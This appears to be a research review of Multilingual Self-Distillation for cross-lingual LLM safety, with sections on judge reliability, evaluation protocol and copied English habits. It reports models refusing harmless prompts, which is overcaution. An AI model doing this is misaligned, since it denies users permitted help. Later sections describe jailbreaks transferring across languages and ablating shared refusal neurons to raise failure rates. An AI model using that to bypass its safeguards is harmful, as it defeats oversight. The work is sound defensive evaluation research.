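After training, about 90% of Qwen3 8B's Swahili failures were invalid answers. A user would rarely get dangerous help from this model in Swahili, but would often get an unusable answer.

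Qin and colleagues do not split the untrained model's failures in this way. In their experiment with o1-mini's answers, Zhang and colleagues found that 87% of untrained Qwen3 8B's Swahili answers were invalid. If the same was true in Qin and colleagues' tests, about 8% of the untrained model's answers were unsafe, barely more than after training. But far more of its answers were valid after training, so the unsafe share of valid answers would have fallen from about 61% to 16%. The model therefore probably became more cautious in Swahili, even though the overall share of unsafe answers hardly changed. This calculation combines two studies and is only a rough guide.

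Invalid answers also explain much of a large difference between the two papers' results. For untrained Qwen3 8B on MultiJail, Zhang and colleagues report a rate of 5.7%, counting only unsafe answers, while Qin and colleagues report 21.68%. Adding the invalid answers that Zhang and colleagues found in Swahili (87%) and Javanese (7.6%) would raise their ten-language average to about 15%.

That leaves more than 6 points unexplained. In Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, the average is 2.7% for Zhang and colleagues and 10.3% for Qin and colleagues, even though the latter describe invalid answers as negligible outside the Qwen models' Swahili. The teams probably ran the model differently. Qwen3 8B scored 92.12% on GSM8K in one paper and 51.60% on the English part of MGSM in the other, although MGSM's problems come from GSM8K. A different reasoning mode, or a length limit that cut some answers short,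 could have affected both the maths and the safety results.

For LLaMA 3 8B, the two papers agree well once both count invalid answers. Zhang and colleagues found that 22.7% of the untrained model's answers were not safe, against Qin and colleagues' 21.21%. However, their results cast doubt on the claim that invalid answers are negligible outside Qwen's Swahili. In a sample of LLaMA 3 8B's answers, GPT-4o labelled 94 of 311 Swahili answers invalid and 129 unsafe, and 139 Javanese answers invalid and 33 unsafe. The Javanese counts add up to 335 for only 315 prompts, so they contain an error, but it is probably too small to make invalid answers negligible.

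This complicates the result for LLaMA 3 8B in Swahili. If about 30% of the model's answers before training were invalid, nearly all of those must have disappeared along with the unsafe ones. Yet its scores on other Swahili tests did not improve, going from 36.43% to 36.25% in general knowledge and from 30.40% to 29.20% in maths. Perhaps a short refusal is easier to write in Swahili than a long explanation. The model may also have started refusing in English, which the judge's instructions allow. Krasnodębska and colleagues saw a similar switch when they trained Llama 3.1 8B only on English refusals. Running a language detector on the saved answers would show whether this happened here.

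### General ability

MSD did little damage to general ability. The table gives average accuracy on the MMMLU knowledge test in 15 languages and the MGSM maths test in 11.

| Model | MMMLU: untrained | Off-policy | On-policy | MGSM: untrained | Off-policy | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.26% | 58.25% | 58.80% | 63.89% | 60.44% | 63.89% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.65% | 66.88% | 66.76% | 64.87% | 75.53% | 74.04% |
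| LLaMA 2 7B | 32.05% | 31.61% | 31.97% | 10.95% | 10.55% | 11.64% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 48.17% | 46.57% | 48.16% | 56.04% | 55.89% | 58.11% |

Qin and colleagues report 12.80% for LLaMA 2's on-policy maths score, but their results for the 11 languages average 11.64%. They seem to have divided the total by ten instead of 11. The corrected score is still slightly higher than before training, so the conclusion does not change.

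Scores in some languages changed more than the averages. Off-policy training lowered Qwen2.5's maths score in Thai from 76.80% to 57.20%, and on-policy training raised LLaMA 3's maths score in Bengali from 38.40% to 52.00%. Each language has 250 problems, so chance can easily explain a change of a few points, but not changes this large.

Qwen3's ten-point gain in maths probably came from MSD teaching the model to finish its answers or give them in the expected form, rather than from better reasoning. Much of the gain was in English, where the score rose from 51.60% to 84.00%, still below what Zhang and colleagues measured on similar problems without any training. Form clearly matters on this test, since Qwen2.5 scored 87.60% in German and 27.20% in French before training, a gap that poor French can hardly explain.

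### How far to trust the judges

GPT-4o assigned all the safety labels in the main results. It had also translated the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and written the training answers for most of the rival methods. To check for bias, Qin and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, a model from another company, judge the PKU-SafeRLHF answers. The table gives the failure rates for the methods that came closest to MSD.

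| Method | GPT-4o: Qwen3 | GPT-4o: LLaMA 3 | GPT-5.5: Qwen3 | GPT-5.5: LLaMA 3 | GLM-5.2: Qwen3 | GLM-5.2: LLaMA 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.08% | 15.82% | 17.15% | 12.17% | 19.62% | 15.33% |
| rDPO | 18.70% | 6.44% | 14.24% | 1.41% | 14.61% | 3.70% |
| SDRRL | 9.12% | 7.70% | 4.61% | 3.10% | 4.60% | 6.10% |
| MPO | 9.08% | 4.38% | 5.28% | 2.38% | 5.91% | 4.65% |
| MSD, off-policy | 6.54% | 1.22% | 4.81% | 1.15% | 3.90% | 3.00% |
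| MSD, on-policy | 7.62% | 1.78% | 4.21% | 1.67% | 4.50% | 2.20% |

All three judges gave the trained models much better safety scores than the untrained ones and ranked a version of MSD first, though the top version differed between judges. MSD's lead over the rival methods was often much smaller with the two newer judges, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2. With GPT-5.5, SDRRL did slightly better than off-policy MSD on Qwen3, and rDPO did slightly better than on-policy MSD on LLaMA 3. With GLM-5.2, on-policy MSD beat SDRRL on Qwen3 by only 0.10 points, or 5 answers out of 5,000. The evidence that MSD makes these models safer is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it works better than the rival methods. However, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 did not score answers to MultiJail, where MSD's lead over SDRRL was larger.

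The team also compared the three judges' labels on each of 280,000 answers. All three agreed on 85.4% of them and split two to one on another 12.8%. Many methods are only a few points apart, so the choice of judge can easily change their ranking.

Plain agreement rates also look better than they should when most answers are safe. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends measures that correct for chance, such as Cohen's kappa:

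*κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)*

Here *p_o* is the share of answers on which two judges agree, and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The correction matters for Qin and colleagues' human check. Five people reviewed 1,956 answers, and their majority verdict matched GPT-4o's label more than 97% of the time. But all these answers came from models trained with MSD, which failed only about 6% of the time, so someone who called every answer safe would have matched GPT-4o about 94% of the time. If the reviewers also found about 6% of the answers unsafe or invalid, 97% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.7, which is still good. The check did not cover the untrained models or the competing methods, so it can't show that GPT-4o labeled their answers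 as accurately.

The reviewers also read Google Translate's English translations instead of the original answers, so, as the team acknowledges, their review does not validate the labels in the original languages. Machine translation can turn clumsy Swahili into smooth English, and a reviewer who sees only the English cannot tell whether the model answered in Swahili at all.

Judges differ most in the languages where MSD matters most. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges of LLaMA 3 8B's answers to MultiJail. The two gave nearly identical counts in English, but in Swahili GPT-4o labelled 88 answers safe and Claude labelled 111 safe, mainly because Claude labelled fewer answers invalid. A single agreement figure for all languages would hide this difference. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages*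 (2026) lists several studies that report only such pooled figures, and one that relies on a figure from English to support its use of a judge in Arabic.

An automatic judge can feasibly be checked in each language separately. For *IndicSafeEval* (2026), two native speakers labelled each sampled answer by the same rules as the judge. On whether an answer was safe or unsafe, the speakers' agreement with the judge (kappa) was 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. No comparable check exists for MSD's answers in Swahili or Javanese.

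### Whether the model learned behaviour or wording

Qin and colleagues argue that MSD transfers the teacher's safe behaviour rather than set phrases in particular languages. As evidence, they measured the KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's token probabilities before and after training. In the six languages absent from the training data, the divergence fell by 29.7% for LLaMA 3 and 32.7% for Qwen3, only slightly less than in the training languages.

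This shows that training moved the student's predictions, in languages the training did not cover, towards those of a teacher that was given the English prompt. Memorising Swahili refusals cannot explain this, because the training data contained none.

But the measurement covers every token, so it cannot separate caution from style. A student could move closer to its teacher by copying its tone, or by learning to begin with the same English reasoning, without becoming better at recognising harm. The size of the divergence is also a poor guide to safety. LLaMA 3's divergence in the new languages after training (0.228) was almost the same as in the training languages before training (0.235), yet it failed on 2.54% of MultiJail prompts in the first case and 9.68% in the second. Qin and colleagues note that closer probabilities do not establish that safety transfers independently of language.

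Two other measurements would test the claim more directly. The first is the "reward gap" from the MPO paper, which compares how probable the model finds a safe answer *y_s* and an unsafe answer *y_u* to the same prompt *x*:

*G = (1/|y_s|) log p(y_s | x) − (1/|y_u|) log p(y_u | x)*

Dividing by the number of tokens in each answer keeps long answers from looking improbable just because they are long. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 1.58 in English, 0.60 in Arabic and 0.05 in Swahili, and the failure rates were 9%, 15% and 57% respectively. If MSD transfers caution, the gap should widen in Swahili. Researchers should measure it with several differently worded refusals to check the model has not just learned to favour one phrase.

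The second test would measure the refusal signal inside the model. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reports that harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili mostly produce less than 10% of the refusal signal seen in English. Successful transfer should strengthen that signal for harmful Swahili prompts, but not for harmless ones. Qin and colleagues did not run either test on their trained models.

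### What the method costs

On-policy MSD takes two to three times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, though the teacher's calculations account for only about a tenth of that time. It also updates all the model's weights and uses up to 83 GB of memory, so it needs a large GPU.

After 30 minutes of training, MSD did much better than fine-tuning and DPO on both MultiJail and PKU-SafeRLHF. On PKU-SafeRLHF, LLaMA 3 failed on 1.82% of prompts with MSD, 9.22% with fine-tuning and 9.16% with DPO, while Qwen3 failed on 9.58%, 20.56% and 19.80%, respectively. More time would not have closed the gap on MultiJail, where both models did better after 30 minutes of MSD than after the full runs of fine-tuning or DPO in the main experiment.

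Qin and colleagues list a data cost of zero for MSD, which excludes computing time and the prompts. Good prompts can cost more than answers. XSafety's makers paid $3,000 for proofreading, whereas Qin and colleagues spent $1,200 on preference pairs from GPT-4o. Developers who need prompts in a new language would have to pay for similar work or accept more errors.

The rival methods can also avoid paying for answers, but their safety results are then worse. When Qwen3 32B, which anyone can run, wrote the training data instead of GPT-4o, Qwen3 8B's failure rate on PKU-SafeRLHF rose from 9.08% to 13.04% with MPO and from 19.00% to 21.45% with ordinary fine-tuning.

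### Replications and newer models

No independent group appears to have repeated the MSD experiments. All the published results come from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the newest of which, Qwen3 8B, dates from 2025. *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning* gives the teacher English context in much the same way, but it tests maths, so it does not replicate the safety results.

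Qin and colleagues also report a single result for each method, so the variation between training runs is unknown. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their training with different random seeds, the standard deviation of the unsafe rate was between 0.33 and 1.10 points, depending on the model. If MSD varies by a similar amount, the 0.14-point difference between its two versions on Qwen3 is too small to distinguish from chance, but the improvements over the untrained models are far too large to be chance.

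Larger and newer models would not all benefit equally from MSD. Of the models that Neuwinger and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5 27B has almost no gap left to close, so Olmo 3.1 32B would be a more useful test of whether MSD works on a larger model.

It is also unknown whether the new caution survives deliberate attacks, because both MultiJail, despite its name, and the PKU-SafeRLHF set consist of plain harmful requests. Such tests can make a model look much safer than it is. Apertus 1.5 8B gave unsafe answers to 1.8% of Neuwinger and colleagues' localised prompts, but to 24.6% when they placed such prompts inside jailbreak text.

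### A minimal evaluation protocol

1. Train the model at least three times with different random seeds. Train one rival, such as SDRRL, on the same prompts, and test both against the untrained model.
2. Leave at least two languages out of training, including one the model writes badly. Have native speakers translate the test prompts or correct machine translations of them.
3. Use at least 300 harmful prompts per language, and repeat some of them inside jailbreak text. Add harmless prompts to measure over-refusal.
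4. Report unsafe and invalid answers separately for every language, along with the share of answers in the user's language. Keep the reasoning mode and length limit the same throughout, and count answers that hit the limit.
5. Use two automatic judges from different companies, neither of which translated the prompts or wrote training answers. Have them read the original answers.
6. Ask two native speakers per language to label a sample without knowing which model wrote each answer. Include plenty of answers that the judges called unsafe or invalid, take some from every model, and report kappa for each language.
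7. Test general knowledge and maths in every language, and check whether wrong answers are really wrong or just in an unexpected form.

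## Finding English habits and errors that were copied

A student model can pass the tests in the previous section and still refuse harmless questions, write refusals in the wrong language or cite another country's laws. To show that it copied such a habit, developers have to compare answers to the same prompts from the teacher, the untrained student and the trained student, and check that the teacher has the habit and that it became more common in the student during training. Qin and colleagues did not make this comparison for Multilingual Self-Distillation (MSD), so most of the evidence here comes from other kinds of training, and some of the risks are only inferred from how MSD works.

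### Refusing in English

MSD could teach a student to refuse in English because its teacher reasons in English and may switch to English when it answers. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B is an extreme example of this behavior. When Krasnodębska and colleagues gave it harmful prompts in 12 languages, it almost always replied with the same one-line English apology. It answered only 0.95% of German prompts in German and 23.6% of Czech prompts in Czech. Its failure rate stayed below 2% in every language, so the safety score did not reflect the problem.

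Switching to another language may even help keep small models safe. The team trained several copies of an 8B Llama model, each on refusals in a single language. The table shows how the copies responded to harmful prompts in Slovak.

| Language of the training refusals | Answers in Slovak | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| French | 7.6% | 1.87% |
| English | 23.4% | 3.63% |
| Slovak | 48.1% | 5.00% |
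| Portuguese | 70.7% | 23.71% |
| Italian | 78.6% | 25.32% |
| Lithuanian | 5.1% | 12.32% |

Apart from the Lithuanian-trained model, the models that answered in Slovak more often also gave more harmful answers. Harmful answers in Slovak cannot explain the whole pattern, because even if all the Italian-trained model's harmful answers were in Slovak, more than half of its answers would still be both safe and in Slovak.

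English training data is not the only cause of wrong-language answers. The model trained only on German refusals answered 17.0% of German prompts in German. Training on all twelve languages lowered the share of French prompts answered in French from 97.9% to 22.3%. These models had lost their original refusals before the experiment and already sometimes used the wrong language, so an ordinary 8B model might be less prone to the problem. The 70B versions nearly always answered in the user's language.

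Developers can find most of these cases by running a language detector on the answers and counting refusals and ordinary replies separately. If the distilled answers are a fixed dataset, they can discard those in the wrong language before training. With on-policy training, they can strengthen the instruction to answer in the target language, but they should then repeat the safety test, because Krasnodębska and colleagues warn that forcing a small model to use the prompt's language can make it less safe.

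A language detector can miss a refusal that mixes two related languages. One Slovak refusal in the team's dataset begins "Omlouvám sa", which combines a Czech verb with a Slovak pronoun. A Slovak would normally write "Ospravedlňujem sa". The dataset had gone through a language filter, and the team's manual review could not have caught the mistake because the reviewer read English machine translations rather than the Slovak text.

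### Stiff phrasing and the wrong level of politeness

English uses "you" for both friends and strangers, while many languages require a choice between familiar and formal address. An English refusal gives the translator or the model no guidance on which to use.

The refusals in Krasnodębska and colleagues' dataset differ in this way, even though Llama 3.1 70B wrote them all from the same English instruction to be firm but respectful. In the published examples, the Polish refusal uses the familiar word for "your", the Slovenian one uses the formal word, and the Lithuanian one is written in the first person plural instead of the singular. The Polish user also wrote informally, so the familiar form may have been appropriate. Reviewers therefore need to read each refusal with its prompt.

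*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence on language quality. It introduced a safety dataset with about 2,000 prompts in each of ten African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Grok 3, xAI's model, wrote country-specific scenarios in English, then two safe and two unsafe prompts for each, along with the answers. Google Translate translated everything, and native speakers checked the meaning, naturalness and safety labels.

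GPT-5.6 Sol then scored ten models' responses to these prompts, in the African languages and in English, for safety, cultural understanding and language quality. The table gives the scores out of 100 for five of the models.

| Model | Safety, English | Safety, African languages | Culture, English | Culture, African languages | Language quality, English | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
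| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 93.4 | 99.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 83.2 | 72.0 | 73.5 | 46.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 66.9 | 47.1 | 75.5 | 43.5 | 53.7 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 78.0 | 36.0 | 59.8 | 27.1 | 65.8 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 78.3 | 32.8 | 74.1 | 8.4 |

Language quality had the largest gap between English and the African languages for all five models. The very low score for gpt-oss-20B could be partly due to answering in English. The judge belongs to the same model family as GPT-5.6 Luna and may have favoured it, but that would not explain the gaps in the other models. The scores also do not separate stiff but correct writing from broken writing, so they give little information about translated phrasing.

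Krasnodębska and colleagues used another model to score fluency separately from whether an answer did what the user asked. However, their 8B model's scores before retraining are identical on both measures in all six low-resource languages, which suggests a copying error in the tables. They also tried translating each task into English and translating the answer back. For the 8B models, these translated answers scored better than direct answers in low-resource languages. Slightly stiff translations may be better if a model writes a language badly.

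The most direct remedy is to have native speakers choose the form of address and write a few sample refusals for different situations before training. After training, native speakers should rate the student's answers for naturalness and politeness separately, without seeing the English versions. Raters who see the English may approve an awkward sentence because they can tell what it was meant to say.

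### Advice meant for another country

When a user doesn't name a country, the teacher may default to the laws, emergency numbers and organisations that are most common in English text. The student can then learn to give the same details in Swahili. Language detectors and safety judges probably won't flag a fluent answer with the wrong phone number.

In Qin and colleagues' example of a parent asking about selling a daughter for sex, the trained model's English reasoning is too general for the question. The daughter is 18, and the Swahili prompt gives the price in Kenyan shillings. The reasoning includes the point that prostitution is illegal in most places, "especially involving minors". It correctly concludes that the request is harmful, but the daughter is not a minor, and the reasoning quoted in the paper contains nothing about Kenyan law. This single example doesn't show that MSD caused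 the habit.

The culture scores in the table suggest that English can sometimes help with local content. For the same African scenarios, Qwen3.5 4B scored 59.8 for cultural understanding in English and 27.1 in the African languages. Models may have learned more about a country than they can express in its languages, although the judge may also have given answers lower scores because they were hard to understand. If the models have this knowledge, a teacher given a detailed English prompt about Kenya could improve the student's local advice. The risk of worse advice is greater for prompts with no local details.

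To look for foreign advice, developers can ask the model about emergencies, mental health, medicines and legal rights in each language without naming a country. Local reviewers should then check every number, law and organisation in the answers, because a detail can look local and still be wrong. In one Slovak training example, the user cites an intellectual property act by number, and the model repeats the number in its refusal and explains what the act protects. A reviewer would need to check that the act exists and that the explanation is correct.

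It is safer to keep helpline numbers out of the training answers and have the application supply them from a maintained list. The user's language is not enough to choose the right number, because a Swahili speaker may live in Kenya, Tanzania or London. The model should therefore ask where the user is or give contacts for several countries.

### Refusing harmless requests

If the teacher refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer process, the student can learn to refuse the same question in Swahili. Qin and colleagues mention tests on harmless prompts but report no results. Their tests of general knowledge and maths are no substitute, because few of those questions sound dangerous. It is therefore unknown how much MSD increases over-refusal.

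A mistranslated training prompt can also teach the student to refuse a harmless question, so new refusals do not always come from English. Developers therefore need to check which prompts the student refuses as well as how many. Neuwinger and colleagues mention two existing tests. LinguaSafe measures oversensitivity in several languages. MORBench uses harmless prompts that are close to the boundary with harmful ones, but it does not cover low-resource languages.

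In a hypothetical audit, developers give the model 200 harmless prompts in English, and it refuses 20. In Swahili, it refuses 6 before training, 3 of which it also refuses in English. After training, it refuses those 6 and 18 more.

| Swahili result | Refused in English | Answered in English | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused before and after training | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Refused only after training | 14 | 4 | 18 |
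| Answered before and after training | 3 | 173 | 176 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The overall rates might seem acceptable, since the model now refuses 12% of the prompts in Swahili and 10% in English. But 14 of the 18 new refusals match refusals in English. Before training, the model answered 194 prompts in Swahili, and it refuses 17 of those in English. If the new refusals had fallen on these 194 prompts at random, the expected number of matches would be

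*18 × 17 / 194 ≈ 1.6*

The student's new Swahili refusals overlap with its English refusals far too much to be chance. Of the prompts it used to answer in Swahili, it now refuses 82% of those it refuses in English (14 of 17) but only 2% of those it answers in English (4 of 177).

The overlap still does not prove that the student copied the refusals. Some harmless questions sound dangerous in any language, and any safety training might make a model refuse them. To test this, developers can train a second student on the same prompts with safe answers from an outside model. If its new refusals match the English ones just as often, the wording of the questions is the more likely cause, but if they match much less often, copying is more likely. Developers should also run the harmless prompts through the actual teacher, including the English prompt and the instruction to reason, because it may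 refuse different questions from the ordinary English model.

For the 14 refusals that match English, developers can change the teacher's instruction until it answers those questions, then add similar harmless questions to the training data. They should keep the audit prompts out of training so they can reuse them. For the other 4, they should look for mistranslations and for words that appear mostly in harmful training prompts. Strict filtering could also increase refusals, because a student trained only on short refusals learns little about answering carefully. However, Zhang and colleagues found that removing boundary answers reduced or even reversed their students' loss of safety.

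The audit also needs a reliable way to recognise refusals. In the African languages, Azime and colleagues often found what they call incidental non-assistance, where a model fails to help because its answer is incomplete or broken. Counting such an answer as a refusal makes the model look safer on harmful prompts and more overcautious on harmless ones. Developers should label each answer as helpful, refused or unusable.

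Ordinary detection software may not be accurate enough for this. On Azime and colleagues' data, an existing multilingual refusal detector had an F1 score below 70, while their own detector, trained on African languages, scored above 90. F1 accounts for both missed refusals and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100.

### Harms that English data leaves out

A teacher cannot pass on caution about a harm it does not detect. Translating the prompt into English may not help, because the translation can replace a local slur with a neutral word or omit the history that makes a slogan threatening. Neuwinger and colleagues argue that handling such harms depends on a model's knowledge of a culture, and that safety training in English cannot supply this knowledge.

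AfriGuard provides some evidence on local harms. Its ten categories draw on existing safety policies and advice from two experts in African AI governance. The scenarios include ethnic tensions, political grievances and access to healthcare. Azime and colleagues chose Grok 3 to write them because other models lacked recent knowledge of the countries or refused to write about sensitive subjects.

When the team asked models to assign each prompt to one of the ten categories, even GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash reached an F1 score of only about 59. Models often scored lowest on categories such as ethical risk and risks to society as a whole. Sunflower Qwen3.5 27B, a model adapted to African languages, scored 58 in English and 55 in the African languages. The gap was only three points, so translating the prompts into English would not have solved the problem. However, some prompts fit several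 categories and only one label counted as correct, so a low score does not always mean a model misunderstood the harm.

Telling safe prompts from unsafe ones was easier, and the best open model scored 90.6 on this task in the African languages. A model may therefore detect that a request is dangerous without identifying why. That may be enough for a refusal, but not for useful advice to someone caught in a local conflict.

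Azime and colleagues found that Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts in African languages, while other specialised safety classifiers tended to flag safe ones. They tested the classifiers on prompts, not model answers, but the result is still a reason not to rely on a single classifier to filter distilled answers in these languages.

When a model lacks local knowledge, developers need examples from elsewhere. Azime and colleagues fine-tuned Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model from Cohere, on AfriGuard prompts and Grok's answers. The fine-tuned model's F1 score for telling safe prompts from unsafe ones in the African languages rose from 75.5 to 86.8. The model also gave fewer broken answers and more proper refusals or redirections. Because the answers came from another model, this result shows the value of local data but not of self-distillation.

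The pairs of safe and unsafe prompts can also be used to test the student. For example, one prompt might ask how to calm an ethnic dispute and the other how to inflame it. A student that refuses both has learned to avoid the subject, while one that answers both has failed to recognize the harm in the second request. Comparing results on these pairs with results on translated English prompts would show whether the student's caution extends to local matters.

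### English jailbreaks that work in other languages

Self-distillation could also pass on the teacher's vulnerability to jailbreaks. If a jailbreak in the English prompt gets the teacher to comply, training moves the student towards complying with the translated version. MSD's training prompts include XSafety's instruction attacks, but Qin and colleagues tested the teacher only on plain harmful requests, so nobody knows how often it complied with the attacks during training. In on-policy training, teacher drift could make this worse once the student has begun a harmful answer.

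A model's internal structure gives another reason for concern. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of a model that support refusals both in English and in other languages. They first identified neurons that contributed strongly to refusing harmful prompts but not to answering ordinary ones. They then linked neurons in neighbouring layers if the two tended to be active together or if changing the earlier one altered the later one. Links that appeared in both English and another language formed that language's shared pathway.

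The team tested whether these pathways mattered by replacing the activity of their neurons with its average level on harmless prompts. The table gives the average failure rate in languages other than English on a translated version of AdvBench.

| Model | Unchanged | Shared pathways disabled | Random pathways of the same size disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.41% | 52.73% | 31.22% |
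| Qwen3 8B | 32.54% | 91.67% | 32.33% |

This is good causal evidence that refusals in other languages depend partly on components that also support English refusals. Puzzlingly, though, disabling a language's entire safety pathway, which includes the shared part, did less damage to Qwen3 8B than disabling the shared part alone, raising its failure rate to 82.71%. The effects of these components evidently do not simply add up.

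An English jailbreak that suppresses the shared components could plausibly also work in other languages, and self-distillation might strengthen the connection. But the experiment altered neurons directly and did not test whether successful English jailbreaks carry over. Stronger shared components could also spread better defences across languages. Miao and colleagues trained less than 1% of Gemma 2 9B's parameters, chosen from its safety pathways, and the model's average failure rate on MultiJail fell from 12.32% to 2.29%.

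To test for copied weaknesses, developers can translate a set of jailbreaks into Swahili and try them on the student before and after training. Attacks that already worked in English but began to work in Swahili only after training may reflect a copied weakness. They could also reflect better Swahili, because a model has to understand a jailbreak before it can follow it. Developers can help distinguish the two by putting harmless requests inside the same jailbreak text. If the model could already follow those instructions before training, better Swahili is a less likely explanation.

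Testing a model on harmless requests can also show whether it resists jailbreaks only by refusing too much. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5 27B gave unsafe answers to fewer than 0.1% of harmful prompts placed inside jailbreak text, but refused 31.1% of harmless ones. Apertus 8B gave unsafe answers to 31.8% of the harmful prompts and refused 5.3% of the harmless ones. If training has passed on a weakness, developers should remove the harmful prompts that the teacher complied with, repair the teacher's English behaviour and train again from the original model.

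### How much of the English style to keep

Some of the English style is worth copying. Someone who makes the same request in English and Swahili should get the same decision in both. Consistent decisions also make it harder to get around a refusal by translating the request, and they let developers explain one policy to all users. Predictable refusals are easier for people to understand and for software to detect.

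These advantages depend mostly on making the same decisions rather than using the same words. gpt-oss-20B's one-line English apology is completely consistent, but it is little use to someone who cannot read English. GPT-5.6 Luna scored above 93 for both safety and cultural understanding in African languages, which suggests that a model can be safe without ignoring local context.

The conflict is harder to resolve when local norms affect the decision itself. Countries have different laws on gambling, alcohol, political speech and sexuality. If developers copy the English decision everywhere, they may impose the assumptions of English-speaking countries. If they follow every local law or majority view, the model might refuse to help a dissident or a member of a persecuted minority. Native speakers can explain what a request means and how an answer will sound, but they will not all agree on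 which decision is right.

Developers should therefore keep the same decisions on serious harms in every language and let native speakers shape the wording. Where the law or the danger differs between countries, they need an explicit policy for when the answer should change, because otherwise the model will default to the teacher's English habits.
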